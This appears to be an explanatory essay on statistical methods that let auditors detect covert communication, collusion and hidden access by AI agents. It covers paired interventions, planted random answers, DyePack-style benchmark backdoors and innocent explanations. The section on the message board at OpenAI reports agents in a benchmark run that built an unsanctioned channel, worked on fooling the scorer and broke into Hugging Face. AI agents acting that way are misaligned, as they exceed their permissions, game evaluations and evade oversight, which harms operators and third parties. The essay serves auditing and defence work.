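When two players in a repeated game of rock-paper-scissors each use every move a third of the time, the mutual information between their moves depends on how often they make the same move.

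| Rounds in which the two players match | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.58 bits |
| 33% (chance) | 0 |
| 50% | 0.08 bits |
| 67% | 0.33 bits |
| 100% | 1.58 bits |

An auditor can use mutual information without guessing the players' plan, because it picks up both partners who copy each other and partners who always avoid each other's move. But in a short record, even unconnected players show some mutual information by chance. Over 100 rounds, they would average about 0.03 bits and exceed 0.07 bits one time in 20, so a pair that matched in half the rounds would be barely distinguishable from them.

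Bonjour and colleagues report that the measure detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors and was also effective in poker. Poker is the harder case because honest players react to the same raises and shared cards, which links their actions without any secret. The auditor has to compare actions in situations where the visible information is the same, as in the conditional independence test. (The collusion tables of Mazrooei and colleagues avoid this by measuring who gains from each action.)

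This problem is more serious for AI agents, because many of them are copies of one model. Suppose two isolated copies set grain prices for different merchants, and each reads the same market report every morning. The report is good on half of all days, and each copy raises its price on 90% of good days and 10% of bad ones. Without ever communicating, the copies make the same choice on 82% of days, and their actions share 0.32 bits of mutual information, about as much as the rock-paper-scissors partners who match in two-thirds of rounds.

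Two copies of an AI system may make correlated decisions because they respond to the same reports. Comparing only days with the same kind of report removes this correlation, provided that the auditor has noticed everything the copies respond to. Because the copies share their training, both may react to a detail that a person would ignore, such as an unusual date format. A better baseline is how often two copies agree when they certainly have no contact. If isolated copies agree on 82% of days, 83% agreement between the suspected copies is little evidence of a covert channel.

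*Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) studies simple programs that try different options and favour whichever has given the best results, with no information about their competitors or even the game. These programs can still collude persistently, and adding a little randomness or asymmetry to otherwise deterministic programs may not prevent it.

### Changing what only one agent knows

An auditor can distinguish communication from similarity by changing something that only one agent can see. For example, the auditor could toss a coin each morning and use the result to decide whether to tell the first of two pricing agents, privately, that its storage costs have risen or fallen. If the agents have no contact, the second agent's prices can't depend on the coin, however alike the models are. If the second agent raises its price on 70% of the days when the first was told its costs had risen, and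 on 30% of the other days, information about the coin is reaching it. By the formula for paired runs, the auditor would need about 21 days of each kind to detect a difference that large.

| Situation | Do the agents act alike? | Does the second agent respond to the first one's private information? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with no contact | Often | No |
| Copies following a plan fixed in advance | Often | No |
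| Copies, with the second acting on the first one's messages | Often | Yes |
| Different models, with the second acting on the first one's messages | Sometimes | Yes |

The auditor first has to block the legitimate routes for information between the agents. If the second agent can see the first one's new price before choosing its own, it may follow that price without using a covert channel. Information can also pass by accident, for instance if higher costs make the first agent do more calculations and slow down a computer that both use. A positive result shows that information passed between the agents, but not that either meant to communicate.

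A negative result doesn't rule out collusion. Two agents that agreed last week on a schedule of high prices can follow it today without communicating. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that pricing programs can keep prices high through schemes that don't depend on the rival's actions, so a test for reactions to the rival would miss them.

Studies of agents that learn to communicate show why researchers should intervene instead of only looking for correlations. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, where another agent changes its behaviour because of them. They trained pairs of agents on small games in which each could send a message before acting. The agents seemed to be announcing their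 moves, judging by a common measure called speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action.

The researchers then trained new pairs but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so that no communication was possible.

| Actions available to each agent | Speaker consistency, normal messages | Messages scrambled | Separate networks for messages and actions |
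|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Scrambling the messages made no real difference. The apparent signals were a by-product of the agents' design, in which one neural network produced both the message and the action. Using separate networks for messages and actions removed most of the effect. When Lowe and colleagues changed messages directly, the other agent showed practically no response in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games.

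Messages and actions can also be uncorrelated even when the receiver depends on every message. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully, and the other's best reply is to copy it in half the games and do the opposite in the rest. Averaged over all games, the message and the reply look unrelated. The auditor has to change the message within a single game to see its effect. Lowe and colleagues also advise against blanking messages out, because a neural network may behave strangely when its input looks unfamiliar, even if the messages contained nothing useful.

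### The message board at OpenAI

The messages that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents wrote to one another in July 2026 were readable without a behavioural test. METR found more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' unsanctioned board, mostly about ways to fool the scorer of a hacking benchmark. METR found the clipped messages hard to interpret without a lot of context, but OpenAI had trouble at an earlier stage, noticing that a server for installing software had become a message board and recognizing why that mattered.

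OpenAI's technical report describes how OpenAI discovered the board, which METR's investigation didn't cover. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced the activity to a benchmark run in which agents were using the server as a message board. They advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded the server and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outage prompted the investigation that found the agents had compromised the server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the board, but the agents had created another by 8 July.

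OpenAI detected the later activity on 19 July, through an alert about unusual use of credentials. By then the agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had noticed the intrusion separately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an automated system that looks for anomalies in security records detected it. The agents' activity was therefore exposed by logs and an outage, not by their answers to the benchmark.

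A test based on those answers might have found nothing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. A run of correct answers on them would have been very suspicious. Within hours, the agents found a general way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They kept looking for a way around this check, which OpenAI hadn't implemented. OpenAI says that none of this work improved their scores.

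The agents' other actions revealed more. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way into part of Hugging Face's systems, and another reproduced it and posted the details. Hundreds of agents then dropped what they were doing to join in. METR counted 533 agents that had already been using the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly took part.

Similarity between the models could explain some of this. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, many had impossible tasks, and some had exactly the same task, so isolated copies might well think of the same attack. But the agents had started on different days, so if each had thought of it alone, they should have turned to it at different times. Instead, agents that had been running since 8 July and agents that had just started converged on the same target within hours. An auditor would still need to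 rule out a shared cause, such as a change to the server. They would also need to compare these agents with the many that never used the board, because METR's transcripts left those agents out.

A controlled comparison would have given stronger evidence. After the alert in June, OpenAI could have given some agents the usual shared server and others a private copy with the same functions. If agents had switched strategy together only on the shared server, the most likely explanation would have been something that other agents had left there. Nobody would have needed to find the messages first. To learn who had written them and why, METR still had to trace messages back to individual transcripts, which used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days.

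## Can auditors plant information that only a system with access would act on?

Poker players needed thousands of recorded hands to expose cheats like NioNio, because a player who sees every card plays most hands much like one who doesn't. A site that suspected such an account could have tested it faster by sending false cards to anyone viewing hidden hands, then watching for the account to fold a strong hand against a pair of kings that nobody held.

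Auditors can plant a false or random answer to create an opportunity for a suspicious decision instead of waiting for one. They can make the answer always contradict the visible information, so that only a system that had found the answer would have reason to act on it. Planting also works for answers that a model memorizes in training, which paired runs can't test.

### Ten questions with ten options

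An auditor writes ten multiple-choice questions with ten options each. For each question, a computer picks one option at random, and the auditor records it as the answer in a key that the system should never see. A system without access to the key has a one-in-ten chance of matching it on each question, whether the system always finds the right answer, guesses, or picks C whenever it is unsure.

The number of matches therefore follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly five matches in ten is

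252 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵ = 0.149%

where 252 is the number of ways to choose five questions out of ten. Six or more matches add 0.015%, so an honest system gets at least five with a probability of 0.163%, or about once in 612 tries.

| Matches needed to flag a system | No access | Gives the planted answer 30% of the time | Gives it 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.0% | 62% | 99% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 35% | 95% |
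| 5 or more | 0.16% | 15% | 83% |
| 6 or more | 0.015% | 5% | 63% |

The "no access" column is exact, but the last two columns depend on how well the system remembers the plants and how often it acts on them, which the auditor usually doesn't know. Randomness protects systems without access from false accusation, but the test can still miss a system that has access.

Most tests in finance and benchmarking rely on a model of honest behaviour, which can be wrong. In the options-trading study by Augustin and colleagues, for instance, the actual false alarm rate was more than twice the intended 5%. This can't happen with randomly planted information, because the calculation doesn't use any estimate of what an honest system would do.

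The guarantee holds only if the auditor draws a separate answer for each question. If the auditor used a single draw for all ten questions, a system that always picks C would have a 10% chance of matching all ten. A computer should make the draws, because people tend to invent plausible wrong answers, and honest systems make plausible mistakes too. An auditor who wants every planted answer to be wrong can draw from only the nine wrong options. An honest system then has at most a one-in-nine chance of matching each planted answer, and at most a 0.26% chance of matching five or more.

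Planted information can also help locate a leak. An auditor could put one random figure in the forbidden file, another in an old email and a third on a shared server. A match in the agent's answer would then point to the source it had read, though using three figures also gives an honest agent three chances to match one by luck. In *Caveon Speaks Out on IT Exam Security*, Maynes reports that his company did something similar, making small edits to clients' exams to find out when the questions were stolen and by whom.

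### Dye packs for benchmarks

Banks hide dye packs among their notes so that the dye stains stolen money. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks. Before releasing a test, its makers add questions that contain an unusual phrase, such as "Go with your gut feeling" or "Find the hidden gem!". For each phrase, they pick one answer option at random and mark it correct on every question with that phrase. A model that trains on the file learns to pick that option whenever it sees the phrase. Security researchers call this a *backdoor*, and attackers normally use it to make a model misbehave on cue.

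To check a model, the makers find the option it chooses most often for each phrase and count how many phrases match their assigned options. The model doesn't have to follow a phrase every time, because only its most frequent choice counts. With *B* phrases and *K* options, the number of matches for a clean model follows a binomial distribution with *B* trials and success probability 1/*K*. Unlike the older test based on the order of questions, this check needs only the model's answers.

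Cheng and colleagues tried this on five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They replaced a tenth of each dataset with planted questions and trained each model on the result for a single pass. With the original questions, that single pass raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, from 16.1% to 47.5%. In a version with one planted phrase, the same model gave the planted answer 97.5% of the time, up from 9.2% before training.

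The table shows the results with eight phrases. The last column gives the chance that a clean model would get at least as many matches as the contaminated model with the fewest.

| Dataset | Matches, contaminated models | Matches, clean models | Chance for a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 7–8 | 0–1 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Big-Bench-Hard (7 options) | 8 | 0–1 | 1 in 5.8 million |
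| Alpaca (10 ways to begin a reply) | 4–8 | 0 | 1 in 200 |
| MMLU-Pro mixed with other training questions | 5–8 | 0–1 | 1 in 2,300 |

Alpaca's questions have no answer options to choose from, so Cheng and colleagues sorted replies by their opening words. Nine categories were set openings, such as "Ah, an interesting one!", and the tenth was everything else. A clean model's replies nearly always fall into the tenth category, but its chance of a match is still one in ten, because the computer is equally likely to assign any of the ten categories to a phrase. Llama-2 had the weakest result, matching four phrases out of eight. Cheng and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 5.02% for that result, but their formula gives 0.502%.

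A single phrase is a poor test. When Cheng and colleagues used only one on MMLU-Pro, two of the five clean models matched it, perhaps because both favoured the same option when unsure. The 10% is exact only as an average over all the draws the benchmark's makers could have made, but they draw once and use the result for every model. If that draw happens to match one clean model's habits, it will probably match those of closely related models too. Five flagged versions of the same model are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

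The detection rates are less certain than the false alarm rates. These models trained on little besides the test, and even in the mixed experiment the planted dataset supplied 1,500 of about 6,700 questions. A benchmark that ends up in a large model's general training data makes up a far smaller share of that data. Cheng and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test this with billions of words. A single copy of a planted benchmark might leave no detectable trace, as happened with the test sets that appeared only once in Oren and colleagues' experiment.

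### The missing comparison

Authors and newspapers often want to prove that a model trained on text they published years ago without planting anything in it. The usual approach, *membership inference*, checks whether the model predicts the text suspiciously well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this can't be convincing evidence, because nobody can work out its false alarm rate.

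The false alarm rate is the chance that a model trained without the text would predict it just as well. To measure it, the text's author would have to train many copies of a commercial model without the text. That would be enormously expensive, and the author doesn't know what else was in the training data. Researchers have instead tried to estimate the rate from other texts, but Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each approach.

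Some researchers use articles published after the model's training ended, which the model can't have seen. But newer articles mention new people and events, so they may be harder for a model than an old article it never saw. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem. However, the developer may have last collected that kind of text much earlier, in which case researchers are testing for traces of articles that were never in the training data.

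Other tests compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, with Leo Osborne just as likely as Harry Potter, and that a developer carefully removed the books from a model's training data. The model would still assign a far higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles that use the published name. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the books.

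A random string that nobody has reason to repeat avoids these problems. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article and later check how much probability the model assigns to that number compared with the alternatives. If the model had no access to the number, the chance that the number ranks among the top *k* of *N* possible strings is at most *k*/*N*, because only *k* strings can hold those places. With a billion possible numbers, the chance of ranking in the top thousand by luck is at most one in a million. Ranking a billion numbers is impractical, but the newspaper could compare the real one with 999 others drawn at random. The real number would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ranking first by luck.

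Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. One is a watermark, a faint statistical pattern that the owner adds to a text by favouring words from a randomly chosen list. Because the list is random, the false alarm rate is also known. The other is to get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word from a short prompt. This is powerful evidence even without randomization, but its false alarm rate is only known to be tiny, because calculating it would require counting all the ways the passage could plausibly have continued.

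### Wrong answer keys and invisible players

Exam organizers planted wrong answers long before AI developers did. Thieves break into the encrypted files at test centres and sell the answer keys for professional computing exams. Maynes, a former chief scientist at the exam-security company Caveon, describes "Trojan Horse" questions, which are unscored and have a wrong answer in the key. Candidates who know the subject answer them correctly, while those who memorized the stolen key repeat the error. The computing company EMC used such questions and checked its results every month. Maynes estimates that more than 20% of candidates for some popular certifications may use stolen keys. His company sells these services, and he gives no error rates for the method.

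According to Daily Nous' *Am I the unethical one?* (2023), the philosophy professor Garret Merriam found one of his old final exams on the study website Quizlet. He had it removed and uploaded a version with wrong answers, most of them obviously wrong to anyone who had followed the course. That version shared 45 questions with his next final exam, which 96 students took at home. Merriam suspected anyone who gave at least 19 of the 45 planted answers, and 40 students met that threshold. About two-thirds of them confessed.

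Merriam put the chance of 19 matches by coincidence at about one in a hundred. That figure is right if an honest student picks each planted answer a quarter of the time, but if the rate is a fifth, the chance falls to about one in 1,800. The true rate is uncertain because Merriam chose the wrong answers himself. Students who had learned the material would rarely pick an absurd option, so the real false alarm rate was probably lower than he thought. If some planted answers were common misunderstandings, it could have been higher. If he had drawn the planted answers at random, he wouldn't have had to guess the rate. The uncertainty makes little difference for the student who matched 40 of the 45, but Merriam had doubts about one student who was at the threshold.

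A match also doesn't prove intent. Some people use Quizlet for ordinary revision, and Merriam admitted that he should have stated in his syllabus that looking at old exams counted as cheating. A student who revised from the planted exam in good faith would still have the hidden access that the test detects, but might not deserve the same penalty as one who looked up answers during the exam. Critics accused Merriam of entrapment. He replied that he had only set up "a kind of camera" and had done nothing to encourage cheating.

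Game companies plant fake characters to catch players whose cheating software shows them where opponents are, even behind walls. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) describes decoys called hallucinations, which copy a real player's movements but appear only to such software. The company can secretly place one near a suspicious player, and a player who reacts to it reveals the cheat. The report gives no figures on how many cheats the decoys have caught or how often they have misled the company. An honest player who fires at an empty wall could hit a decoy by accident. If the game chose each decoy's position at random from ten equally hidden places, the company could calculate how often that would happen.

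Cheat makers can learn to recognize a decoy that always behaves the same way. Durst and Taylor (2023), in *Reversing Anti-Cheat's Detection-Generation Cycle With Configurable Hallucinations*, therefore made decoys whose behaviour is easy to change. The three popular cheat programs they tested all treated the decoys as real players. Cheat makers then have to detect each new behaviour, which Durst and Taylor think is harder than inventing one.

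The largest result came from a trap that detected access directly, without relying on decisions. Valve, which runs Dota 2, added data that the game never reads in normal play but that a known cheat would read. Silicon Republic's *Valve uses ‘honeypot’ trap to ban 40,000 Dota 2 cheaters* (2023) reports that Valve permanently banned 40,000 accounts in February 2023. 80 Level's *Valve Banned 40,000 Cheaters in Dota* quotes a statement in which Valve expressed "extremely high confidence" in every ban. Because the trap recorded the reading itself, it also caught players who never acted on what they saw. An auditor who can reliably log every access to a planted file should use the same kind of trap with an AI agent.

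### What planting costs

Planting wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key makes its scores less accurate. If a tenth of the answers are random draws from ten options, a model that solves every question correctly without having seen the key scores about 91%, because it matches all of the real answers and, by luck, a tenth of the planted ones, while a model that has memorized the key scores 100%. The benchmark's makers can leave the planted questions out of the official score, or add them to the test instead of replacing real questions. But they have to keep the list of planted questions secret, so anyone else who runs the benchmark will get distorted results.

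Planting a false fact can do harm when the system is doing live work. For example, an agent that relies on a planted stock weight of 1,420 tonnes may sell wheat that the merchant doesn't have. Auditors can avoid this by planting false facts only in a test copy of the system's environment, or by choosing facts that affect only a harmless decision, such as which of two equally good trucks the agent sends.

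Planted information may also reach systems that never accessed the protected file. If somebody quotes a planted answer in a blog post, a model can learn it there, and an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model had trained on the test. A believable false fact can change decisions, but people may also repeat it because it is believable. A meaningless string hidden in a page's code is unlikely to spread, but it is also unlikely to change any decision, and a developer can filter it out.

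A capable system that can work out the right answer may notice that the planted answer is wrong and ignore it. A developer could also have a strong model answer every question in a dataset and remove those where its answer differs from the key. That would remove most of the planted answers and leave the rest of the test in the training data, so the contaminated model would pass the audit. Cheng and colleagues accept that such defences may work, but argue that they make cheating take more effort. A low number of matches with the planted answers is therefore weak evidence of innocence, especially if the developer knows about the method.

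Finally, planted information can't reveal anything about decisions a system made before the auditor planted it. Cheng and colleagues designed DyePack for new benchmarks and note that it can't protect those already released. Accidental errors in an old answer key are a rough substitute, but they weren't chosen at random, so the auditor can again only estimate the false alarm rate.

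## What innocent explanations produce the same decisions?

Planting a random answer rules out most innocent explanations in advance, but auditors often have to judge past decisions about facts that nobody randomized. Such a decision can match the hidden fact because the system was lucky, made a mistake that happened to help, or had an objective the auditor hadn't considered. The system may also have used permitted information that the auditor overlooked, or been better at the task than the auditor expected.

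### The jack-four call

On 29 September 2022, Robbi Jade Lew, a newcomer to high-stakes poker, faced an all-in bet from the professional Garrett Adelstein on Hustler Casino Live, a show streamed from a California casino. Know Your Meme's *Poker World Gets Its Own Cheating Scandal* (2022) lists the cards. Lew had the jack of clubs and the four of hearts, and the shared cards so far were two tens, a nine and a three. Adelstein had the eight and seven of clubs, which could still become a straight or a flush but were worth nothing yet. Lew called with only a jack and won a pot of $269,000.

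A jack loses to almost everything, including most bluffs, because a bluffing player often holds a higher card. Adelstein had one of the few hands it could beat. Of the 44 possible last cards, 24 would win the pot for Lew. If the call cost her $109,000, the sum in the article's headline, a player who could see both hands would expect to gain

(24/44) × 269,000 − 109,000 = $37,700

The call was therefore bad given only Lew's cards but good given both players' cards, which is the pattern the two-set rule is meant to detect. Adelstein accused her of colluding with another player and an employee of the show. She denied it, and Tinoco reported in the Palisadian-Post that half the pot went back to Adelstein.

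The show's owner spent more than $100,000 on a nearly three-month investigation by cybersecurity, legal and private investigation firms. The Los Angeles Times' *Poker cheating investigation ends with ‘no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing’* (2022) reports that they took the table apart and found no tampering. Card Player adds that a device intercepting the cards' radio signals would have received only serial numbers. However, anyone in the production room could have seen the players' cards by turning their head. An employee who had been in the control room took $15,000 of Lew's chips after the game, which could have been a share of the winnings or an ordinary theft. He said he had acted alone, and investigators found no earlier link between him and Lew. Lew had also been playing with money from another player at the table without disclosing it.

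The inquiry's report found no credible evidence of cheating and added that this "does not mean that no wrongdoing occurred".

Innocent explanations also fit the call. If Lew had misread her four as a three, she would have thought she had two pairs, and calling would have been much less strange. She may have wanted excitement more than profit, especially since she was playing with somebody else's money. She may also have noticed something in Adelstein's manner that suggested a bluff. Players are allowed to use that information, but no record of the cards would contain it.

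A player's other decisions could help to distinguish these explanations, because a series of calls can provide evidence that a single call can't. If a reckless player made 20 equally wild calls, each with a 45% chance of winning, she would win about nine. She would win 18 or more by luck in only about one of every 28,000 such sets, so that record would suggest that she knew which calls to make.

The same approach works for AI systems, with a different comparison for each explanation.

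| Innocent explanation | Evidence that would support it over hidden access |
|---|---|
| Luck | The system's decisions stop matching the hidden facts in new cases |
| Error | It makes similar mistakes when they do harm |
| Different goals | It makes the same choice when the hidden fact favours another one |
| Overlooked permitted information | Its advantage disappears when the auditor takes that information away |
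| Greater skill | Copies without the hidden fact make the same decision |

### A bridge code that failed in court

A long record can also leave a tribunal unconvinced. Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, two leading bridge professionals, played for Monaco at the 2014 European championships. Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, watched the videos and suspected that the pair were signalling by how they placed their opening leads. A vertical card seemed to mean that the player had an ace, king or queen in that suit that the partner couldn't see, and a horizontal card seemed to mean that the player had none.

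An expert for the European Bridge League classified 112 leads.

| Position of the card | Unseen ace, king or queen | None |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 42 | 5 |
| Horizontal | 3 | 62 |

He put the odds of such a match under random placement at 1 in 675 quintillion. The league banned each player for five years and banned them for life from playing as a pair. They appealed, and in January 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the bans by a majority in *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League*.

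The court applied a standard called "comfortable satisfaction", which lies between a balance of probability and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The standard rises with the seriousness of the charge, so the court wanted a high level of certainty. It also held that the league had to prove the players had agreed on this particular code and used it.

The majority found several problems. At least 15 cards lay at an angle that could count as diagonal, and eight of the 112 leads contradicted the code. In some hands, the players had acted against the information they were supposedly exchanging. The code also seemed to conflict with the pair's legal system of leads, in which the jack was a high card. The league's own experts accepted that they might have found only part of a code.

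These objections make the figure of 1 in 675 quintillion unreliable, but they don't make random placement plausible. Even if all 15 diagonal cards counted as failures, 89 of the 112 leads would still match, compared with about 58 expected by chance, and the probability of that is below one in a hundred million. The majority raised a stronger objection when it asked whether the partner had used the signals. A player might place cards from strong suits differently out of habit, without anybody reading the placement, though Fantoni and Nunes didn't offer that explanation.

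The ruling stated that it was not a finding that the players were innocent. The league kept excluding them from its events, according to IMP's *EBL blijft Fantoni en Nunes weren* (2018). An auditor may likewise have enough evidence to remove an AI system from sensitive work but not enough to accuse its developer of cheating.

### Goals and beliefs that fit the same action

To infer what a system knew from what it did, an auditor has to assume something about what it wanted. Lourenço, Mattila and colleagues (2020), in *How to Protect Your Privacy?*, describe a theorem for the case where the observer knows the decision maker's costs. The decision maker gives each possible state of the world a probability, π₁, π₂ and so on, and chooses the action *u* with the lowest expected cost:

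π₁ × cost(1, u) + π₂ × cost(2, u) + …

The observer works backwards from the action to find every assignment of probabilities that would make it the best choice. The theorem gives the exact set of these assignments when the costs are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no second dip) and the limits on the actions are linear. If the visible information supports beliefs outside this set, the decision maker either had other information or failed to choose the best action.

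Suppose an investor divides some money between cash and a share. The share returns 16% on average in a boom and nothing in a slump, with a variance of 0.04 in both. In a version of Lourenço and colleagues' own investment example, the investor puts a fraction *u* into the share to minimize

caution × 0.04 × u² − expected return × u

The best fraction of the money to put into the share is the expected return divided by the product of 0.08 and the investor's caution. An investor who puts in half could therefore have any of these combinations of caution and expected return.

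| Caution | Expected return | Believed chance of a boom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 25% |
| 2 | 8% | 50% |
| 3 | 12% | 75% |

If public information puts the chance of a boom at 25%, the investor with a caution of 1 is behaving normally, while the one with a caution of 3 seems to know that a boom is coming, even though their investments are identical. Lourenço and colleagues note that an observer who doesn't know the costs may be able to estimate them from the decision maker's choices. An auditor could do this with choices made when there was no secret to know, provided the decision maker's goals haven't changed since.

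*Inverse Active Sensing* (2020), which infers priorities from behaviour, notes that more than one combination almost always fits. But a decision that isn't quite optimal may not fit any combination, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) explains. The auditor therefore has to allow for imperfect reasoning, which creates even more possible explanations.

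*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Any reward function can explain any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. The investor could want profit and plan well, or want losses and always choose the action that works worst for that goal. Observing more behaviour can't distinguish these descriptions, because they always predict the same actions, and neither can preferring the simpler one, because they are about equally simple. The paper concludes that an observer needs assumptions about goals or reasoning that behaviour alone can't supply.

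An auditor looking for hidden access can check whether the truck agent's detours match a coin that it can't see. Unusual goals or poor planning could explain why the agent often takes the detour, but not why its detours match the coin. Unknown goals are therefore a serious problem when the auditor has a single past decision, but a much smaller one when there are many decisions and the hidden fact was random.

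### Bids that no permitted information could justify

Regulators who look for bid-rigging don't know everything an honest company could have known about its own costs and its rivals. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) therefore flag only bids that no such information could justify.

One study examined about 7,100 city and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan, in which the lowest bidder gets the contract at the price it bid. Bids that lost by a very small margin were surprisingly rare, so winners could often have asked for slightly more and still won.

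Let *b* be a company's bid, *c* its cost and D(b) its own estimate of the chance that *b* will win. If the company wants to make a profit on the contract and prefers *b* to a higher bid *b′*, then

(b − c) × D(b) ≥ (b′ − c) × D(b′)

which rearranges to

b × D(b) − b′ × D(b′) ≥ c × [D(b) − D(b′)]

The right-hand side can't be negative, because costs aren't negative and a higher bid never has a better chance of winning. So b × D(b) is at least b′ × D(b′), which means that raising a competitive bid by 1% must reduce the chance of winning by about 1% or more.

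The regulator can't see D(b), a company's estimate of its chance of winning with bid b. But companies learn the results of past auctions, so over many auctions their estimates should on average match how often such bids really win, whatever private information they have. If a company could have raised all its bids by 1% and won just as often, those bids can't be competitive under any combination of costs and private information.

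A second test is whether a lower bid would have been more profitable. In the city of Tsuchiura, bidding 2% less would have raised a company's chance of winning from 22.6% to 66.2%. For a company whose bid was 10% above its cost, that would have more than doubled the expected profit, from 2.1% of the original bid to 4.7%. Using both tests and assuming that companies add at least 2.5% to their costs, Chassang and colleagues calculate that at most 40% of the bids in Tsuchiura were competitive.

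The pattern seems related to collusion. After Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of companies in the national data, the gap between winning and losing bids disappeared in three of them. Random mistakes are a poor explanation because they would tend to fill the gap. But Chassang and colleagues accept that a company with persistently wrong beliefs about its rivals could fail the tests without colluding.

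This caution lets many guilty companies pass, and an auditor who applies the same standard to an AI system will also miss many cases. Repeatedly giving a random four-digit code would meet the standard, because no permitted document could reveal the code. An unusually good estimate of the wheat in a warehouse wouldn't, because the documents might contain a clue that the auditor missed.

*Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes another comparison that separates collusion from a legitimate advantage. A dairy that already supplies a school district may win again because its costs are lower. But when the two lowest bids are almost tied, the winner and the loser should be equally likely to be the current supplier. This was roughly true of school milk auctions in most of Ohio. Around Cincinnati, where dairies had agreed to let current suppliers win, about 80% of narrow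 winners were current suppliers, compared with about 20% of narrow losers.

### When the system is better than its auditor

Skill is the hardest innocent explanation to rule out for an AI system, because the auditor may have no equally capable system to compare it with. Suppose a new model solves 60% of a set of difficult problems without the answer key and would solve 95% with it. The auditor estimates how many the new model would solve without the key from an older model, which solves 5%.

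| Honest reference | Factor by which one solved problem raises the odds of access | Factor after three |
|---|---|---|
| The older model, 5% | 19 | 6,859 |
| The new model itself, 60% | 1.6 | 4 |

If auditors compare a system against the wrong reference, three successes it achieved without a leak look like overwhelming evidence of one. More data makes this worse, because each further insight counts as another suspicious decision. The error also grows with each generation of models if auditors keep using the previous generation for comparison.

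The best remedy is a paired run with copies that lack the hidden information, because they have the same skill and habits, and probably the same goals. For a near-tie comparison, an auditor could select past cases in which fresh copies divide evenly between two options. If the system under audit chose the better option in 18 of 20 such cases, skill would be a poor explanation, because equally skilled copies would do that well only about once in 5,000 tries.

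This remedy works only if the copies have the same tools, time and documents as the original. Otherwise, the auditor will conclude that the original had hidden information when it was only better equipped. As with any paired run, the comparison also fails if the model memorized the fact in training. Developers also retire models, so the version that made the decision may no longer exist.

An honest model may also reach a decision through a rare insight. If it notices a decisive footnote in one run out of 100, there is a 37% chance that a hundred reruns will all miss it. An auditor who sees that none of the reruns repeated the decision might then conclude that it required hidden information.

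An auditor can look for an innocent explanation by trying to derive the answer from the visible information. In the warehouse example, the auditor can confirm that the footnote about the scale accounts for the difference between 1,210 and 1,344 tonnes. This shows that the agent could have reached the answer honestly, but not that it did, since a model that already has the answer can look for a justification afterwards. Failing to find a derivation is only weak evidence of hidden access when the model is more capable than the people searching.

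### Most alarms can be false even with a good test

Even a test with a correct honest reference can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an organization audits 10,000 systems, of which 10 have hidden access. Its test flags half of the systems that have access and 0.1% of those that don't. It therefore flags 5 systems with access and about 10 without.

| | Audited | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden access | 10 | 5 |
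| No hidden access | 9,990 | About 10 |

Only about a third of the flagged systems have hidden access. A flag is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of access by 500, but the odds started at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 2. A clean result lowers the chance of access only from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,000, and five systems with access still pass.

Concluding that a flagged system has only a 0.1% chance of being innocent, because an innocent system would be flagged only 0.1% of the time, is the *prosecutor's fallacy*. It confuses how likely the evidence is if the accused is innocent with how likely the accused is to be innocent given the evidence. Marjolaine Viret, an expert for Fantoni and Nunes, accused the league's statisticians of this mistake. She was right about the logic, but the statisticians' odds were so extreme that the base rate would hardly matter if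 their calculation were sound.

The greater danger with such numbers is that luck is the only innocent explanation they account for. Suppose there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that whoever classified the cards let the theory influence doubtful cases enough to create the match. The evidence could then multiply the odds of guilt by at most about a thousand, however small the calculated probability of a match by luck.

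A second test can remove most false alarms if they were due to luck. If the ten false alarms in the first test were, the organization can retest all 15 flagged systems on new cases and expect to flag two or three guilty systems and almost certainly no innocent ones. But if the false alarms came from honest models that were better than the reference, a second test with the same reference will flag most of them again. The second test therefore needs different weaknesses. For instance, it could use a planted answer instead of an estimate of honest skill.

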